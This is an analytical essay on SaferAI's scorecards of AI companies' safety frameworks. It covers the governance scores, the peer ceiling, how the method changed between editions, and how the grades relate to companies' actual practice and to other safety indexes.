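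OpenAI scores 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations, although OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. OpenAI scores another 90% because a board committee can review the leaders' decisions and the board can reverse them. Naver also scores 90% there because its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decisions. Anthropic is the only company with substantial oversight from outside the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the reports behind each deployment decision, though the framework gives the trust a consultative role on policy changes and no veto.

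Seven companies score 0% on internal audit. External audit is more common, but Anthropic limits its roughly annual reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic followed every step without judging whether its safeguards worked.

A company can score zero in this dimension and still have the institution in question. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA score 0% for a board committee that oversees risk. US law requires them, as listed companies, to have audit committees, but their frameworks give those committees no role in AI risk. The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's 12%. Its previous framework named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues record the change, but their summary of the company still praises it for having those councils.

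Culture and transparency carry less weight. NVIDIA scores 75% for risk culture because it promised safety drills and regular interviews with its engineers. Anthropic and G42 each score 90% for letting staff report violations anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. Microsoft scores 90% for giving the clearest public account of its governance structure.

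G42 comes second in governance, its best dimension, with the framework that SaferAI helped to write. G42 states on its website that METR also collaborated on the document, and in a press release it credits both organisations with helping to shape its approach to governance and mitigation. It scored 90% for annual external audits and 90% for a management risk committee, a criterion on which no other company exceeds 25%. Nobody has published which provisions came from SaferAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of G42's high scores reflects the company's own work.

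### The peer ceiling

A company that copied the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The newest version of the paper puts this ceiling at 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. The 28% it also lists under "best in class" is OpenAI's actual score. The 54% ceiling for risk treatment seems to be a small error, since recombining the best scores gives about 57%. Correcting it would raise the overall ceiling by less than a point.

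The ceiling is good evidence that companies can publish stronger commitments, because at least one company has already published each of them. It is weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not follow their own frameworks and that what suits one may not suit another. The ceiling is also probably too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours the graders' most generous judgements.

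Companies with less capable models can also make ambitious promises more easily, because they may never have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. SaferAI did not recalculate the ceiling from those five alone, but doing so gives about 49%. Most of the drop comes from governance, where the ceiling falls from 75% to about 62%. Leaving out only G42 lowers the overall ceiling by about 1.5 percentage points. Neither such promises nor SaferAI's own drafting therefore explains much of the gap between the ceiling and the median.

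The gap is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and smallest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 22. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices long established elsewhere, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented yet. Their explanation for risk analysis fits the demand for proof that paired thresholds keep risk below a tolerance. Jackson and colleagues were still drawing up an agenda of open questions for quantitative risk modelling in September 2026.

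It fits other criteria less well. No company scores above 10% for consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance, and all score 0% for guaranteeing evaluators' independence. Companies could do both without a scientific advance. The highest scores on criteria like these are low only because no company has yet committed to doing what they require.

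## How the method changed between editions, and what a score can show

SaferAI has published three editions of its grades. The first, in October 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Campos told Chow that SaferAI wanted to fill a gap until governments made such assessments themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, endorsed the project, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework". Billy Perrigo reported the second edition's scores in TIME in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues published the third edition as a paper in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

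| | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025, revised March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six | Five with reported scores | Twelve |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Dimensions | Identification; tolerance and analysis; mitigation | Governance added | Same four |
| Evidence | All public documents | Safety frameworks only | Safety frameworks only |
| Anthropic | 2.2 (44%) | 35% | 34% |
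| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About twice Meta's score | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI replaced its five-point scale with 65 criteria to give companies more specific advice. It later graded every company with a published safety framework, partly so that good ideas from smaller companies would count. This rule can leave out companies that would previously have scored poorly. In 2024, xAI scored 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management, and Mistral AI was rated "very weak". Mistral still has no framework, so it now gets no score.

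SaferAI left governance out in 2024 because a company's internal structures affect how well it does everything else, so scoring them separately might count the same strength twice. It said it would return to the problem, and in 2025 it made governance a quarter of the grade.

Some double counting remains. One sentence earned Anthropic 50% for third-party validation of its risk models and also earns it credit in two other dimensions, for outside vetting of how it monitors its safeguards and for internal audit. Similarly, when xAI dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores on three criteria.

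### Comparing scores over time

Dividing the 2024 scores by five puts them on the same scale as the later ones but doesn't make them comparable. For example, Anthropic's score fell from 44% to 35%, but both its policy and SaferAI's method had changed.

The first edition graded version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy and the second graded version 2.2. Days before releasing the Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed commitments that it would tackle insider threats by the time it released models of that calibre. TIME attributed part of the fall in Anthropic's score to this revision, which Campos called "very bad process". SaferAI's staff had already criticised version 2.0 for replacing precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions.

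The insider-threat change can explain only a little of the fall. Under the current weights, the criteria on protecting a model from theft make up about 6% of the grade. Losing 25 points on each of them would lower a company's grade by 1.5 percentage points.

Adding governance raised Anthropic's overall score in July 2025, because it scored 48% on governance and averaged about 31% on the other three dimensions. On the subjects that both editions covered, its score therefore fell by roughly 13 points. Vaguer wording in the policy, stricter checklists and the exclusion of other documents could all have contributed to the fall. The exclusion alone could matter a good deal. For example, Anthropic's 2022 research on open-ended testing could earn it nothing in July 2025 for seeking unknown risks, a topic worth 5% of the grade. Separating these causes would require grading Anthropic's 2023 policy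 on the 2025 criteria, which nobody appears to have done.

The rises at xAI and Meta are easier to interpret because neither had a safety framework in October 2024 and both had published one by the following spring, though xAI's was still a draft. Their scores rose even though SaferAI had narrowed the evidence it would accept. Google DeepMind's fall is the most likely to reflect the new scope. Campos told TIME that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. SaferAI could give credit for that research in the first edition but not in the second.

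Comparison should be simpler from July 2025 onward, since Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can track progress. The four dimensions and their weights stayed the same, although SaferAI merged five criteria on searching for unknown risks into two. Yet Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%, while xAI's rose from 5% to 22%. The July scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) make it possible to trace both changes:

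| Criterion | Share of dimension | Meta, July 2025 → March 2026 | xAI, July 2025 → March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known risks | 20% | 25% → 25% | 25% → 50% |
| Justifies leaving risks out | 20% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Has and publishes risk models | 16% | 90% → 50% | 0% → 50% |
| Defines its modelling method | 11.2% | 75% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Has outsiders validate risk models | 8% | 50% → 25% | 0% → 50% |

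Meta's framework dates from February 2025, so SaferAI graded the same text both times, and the drop in Meta's score comes entirely from regrading. The criterion on publishing risk models accounts for 6.4 of the roughly ten points lost.

Stelling and colleagues don't explain the change, but their comments on xAI suggest a possible reason. They call xAI's step-by-step account of making a weapon the only risk model published in any framework, and Meta's threat scenarios contain no such sequence. The graders recheck the other companies whenever one revises its framework, so they may have come to expect such a sequence after xAI published its account in August 2025. If so, Meta lost points partly because a competitor had written something more detailed.

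xAI's own rise probably reflects its new document. It gained eight points in this dimension for publishing risk models, five for covering more risks and four for outside validation. But its overall grade fell from 18% to 16%, which means that its scores in the other three dimensions fell by about 25 points in total. Stelling and colleagues trace part of this loss to the rewrite, in which xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places. The February draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, while the August version says "we may notify" them.

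Google DeepMind's grade stayed at 20% even though the company had also replaced its framework. Its coverage of known risks rose from 25% to 75%, but Stelling and colleagues list five changes that weakened the document. For example, version 2.0 described a doubling in the pace of AI research as a dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 gives no figure. The new version also lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models. A company's total score can therefore stay the same even when its commitments change a lot.

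Weaker wording doesn't prove that a company has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed, or may have simplified its public text while improving its internal procedures. They object that xAI and DeepMind gave no reasons for their changes, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Changes of one or two percentage points mean very little. The March 2026 paper gives Anthropic 34% in one table and 35% in another, and Meta 21% and 22%. The peer ceiling rose from 51% in an earlier version from that month to 54% in the newest version because the team recalculated the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation.

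### Documents and practice

After the July 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the reports by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This correctly describes SaferAI's scope, because SaferAI had deliberately stopped counting research papers and model cards (documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests).

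Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for grading safety frameworks alone:

- A framework commits a company to continuing a practice, while a research paper or model card may describe something it did once.
- Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour the largest.
- Model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that graders can't compare them consistently.

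The best of these reasons is that a commitment differs from a single event. This answers part of DeepMind's complaint, because the public can't learn from good research what DeepMind will do when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. The argument about fairness is weaker, because the narrower scope favours companies that put their procedures into one detailed policy over companies that describe them elsewhere.

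Even choosing which policy to grade can be difficult. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but SaferAI graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

The narrow scope can also protect a company from criticism in its rating. Campos called Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information an "egregious failure", but the criteria did not cover it because SaferAI scores promises, not releases.

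Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down, but argue that their criteria concern practices a company should disclose, so a low score still means that its framework probably describes inadequate risk management. However, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues regard this liability as part of the accountability a framework should provide, but if lawyers soften the wording in response, scores could fall without any change in how engineers test or protect models.

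The opposite error, overrating a company that breaks its promises, is more serious for anyone who treats a grade as a measure of safety. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results in its draft framework, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Grok 4's results on tests of hacking skill also exceeded thresholds in the draft, and the final framework, published a month later, omitted them.

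Under SaferAI's criteria, the missing thresholds could affect a company's score but the broken promise could not. In March 2026, xAI scored 75% for its commitment to report publicly on risks, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score. Stelling and colleagues conclude that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps its word, and they cite Grok 4 as an example.

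### Other scorecards

The comparison between Meta and Google DeepMind shows the effect of scope most clearly. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead. AI Lab Watch considers a wider range of evidence, including safety research and model cards. SaferAI rewards Meta for explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, and marks DeepMind down for hedged wording.

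Before rounding, Meta's lead is less than one point. Its advantage on risk modelling, where it scored 41% to DeepMind's 13%, is worth 2.8 points of the overall grade, so DeepMind would lead if the two had tied on that topic. SaferAI's results therefore suggest that the two companies' written commitments are about equally weak, not that Meta has the better framework. DeepMind could still be doing much more safety work than Meta.

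The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) supports this reading. DeepMind received a C- overall and Meta a D, but both received a D+ for safety frameworks. DeepMind's advantage came from other categories, such as information sharing, where it received a B and Meta a D.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute gave its reviewers SaferAI's scores among other indicators. The reviewers may have agreed with SaferAI about safety frameworks partly because they trusted it. The grades in other categories draw on other evidence, so they are a more independent check on how a company behaves.

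The institute has continued to use broader evidence. For its latest index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public policies, research, news reports and a company survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The survey lets companies describe unpublished practices, which would address DeepMind's complaint, but the reviewers then have to rely partly on the companies' own accounts. Four companies, including xAI, did not respond to the survey.

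In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind kept the top three places. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta therefore still ranks behind DeepMind in this index, whose reviewers consider more than safety frameworks.

### The grades in late 2026

The March 2026 scores appear to be the latest full set that SaferAI has published with its reasons. They do not cover version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, or version 3.1, which followed on 2 April, and SaferAI does not appear to have published a grade for either. By September 2026, when SaferAI posted the paper by Jackson and colleagues, its website nonetheless labelled the link to the ratings "Tracker", which suggests continuous updates.

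A new grade for Anthropic could be higher or lower. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause, which version 3.0 no longer makes unilaterally. Anthropic scored 50% on SaferAI's criterion on pausing, which counts for 3.25% of the grade. Falling to zero on that criterion would lower Anthropic's grade by about 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI if nothing else changed.

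Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on external review that covers how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they start and what access they get. SaferAI's checklists include this kind of detail in several places, so Anthropic could gain credit there. Anthropic also published a long explanation of the new policy. Stelling and colleagues praise that openness, although no criterion gives a company credit for explaining why it weakened a promise.

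Campos hoped from the start that public grades would push companies to improve. In October 2024 he told Chow that he hoped xAI would publish something within six months, and it did. But xAI and Meta had both promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by early 2025, and Meta's appeared at about the same time, so the grade probably wasn't the main reason xAI published.

SaferAI's clearest influence on a company's framework is at G42, but it came from helping to write the framework, not from grading it. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. One of the four references they cite, a survey of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, was evidently included by mistake. The others concern corporate reputation and the shaming of corporate offenders, not AI developers.

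The companies' revisions to their frameworks after the July 2025 edition show little sign of influence from the grades. xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks within about two months, and both weakened commitments that earn credit under SaferAI's criteria. Neither added a promise not to interfere with what outside testers report, one of the easiest improvements available, although all five companies had scored 0% for such a promise in open-ended testing in July 2025.
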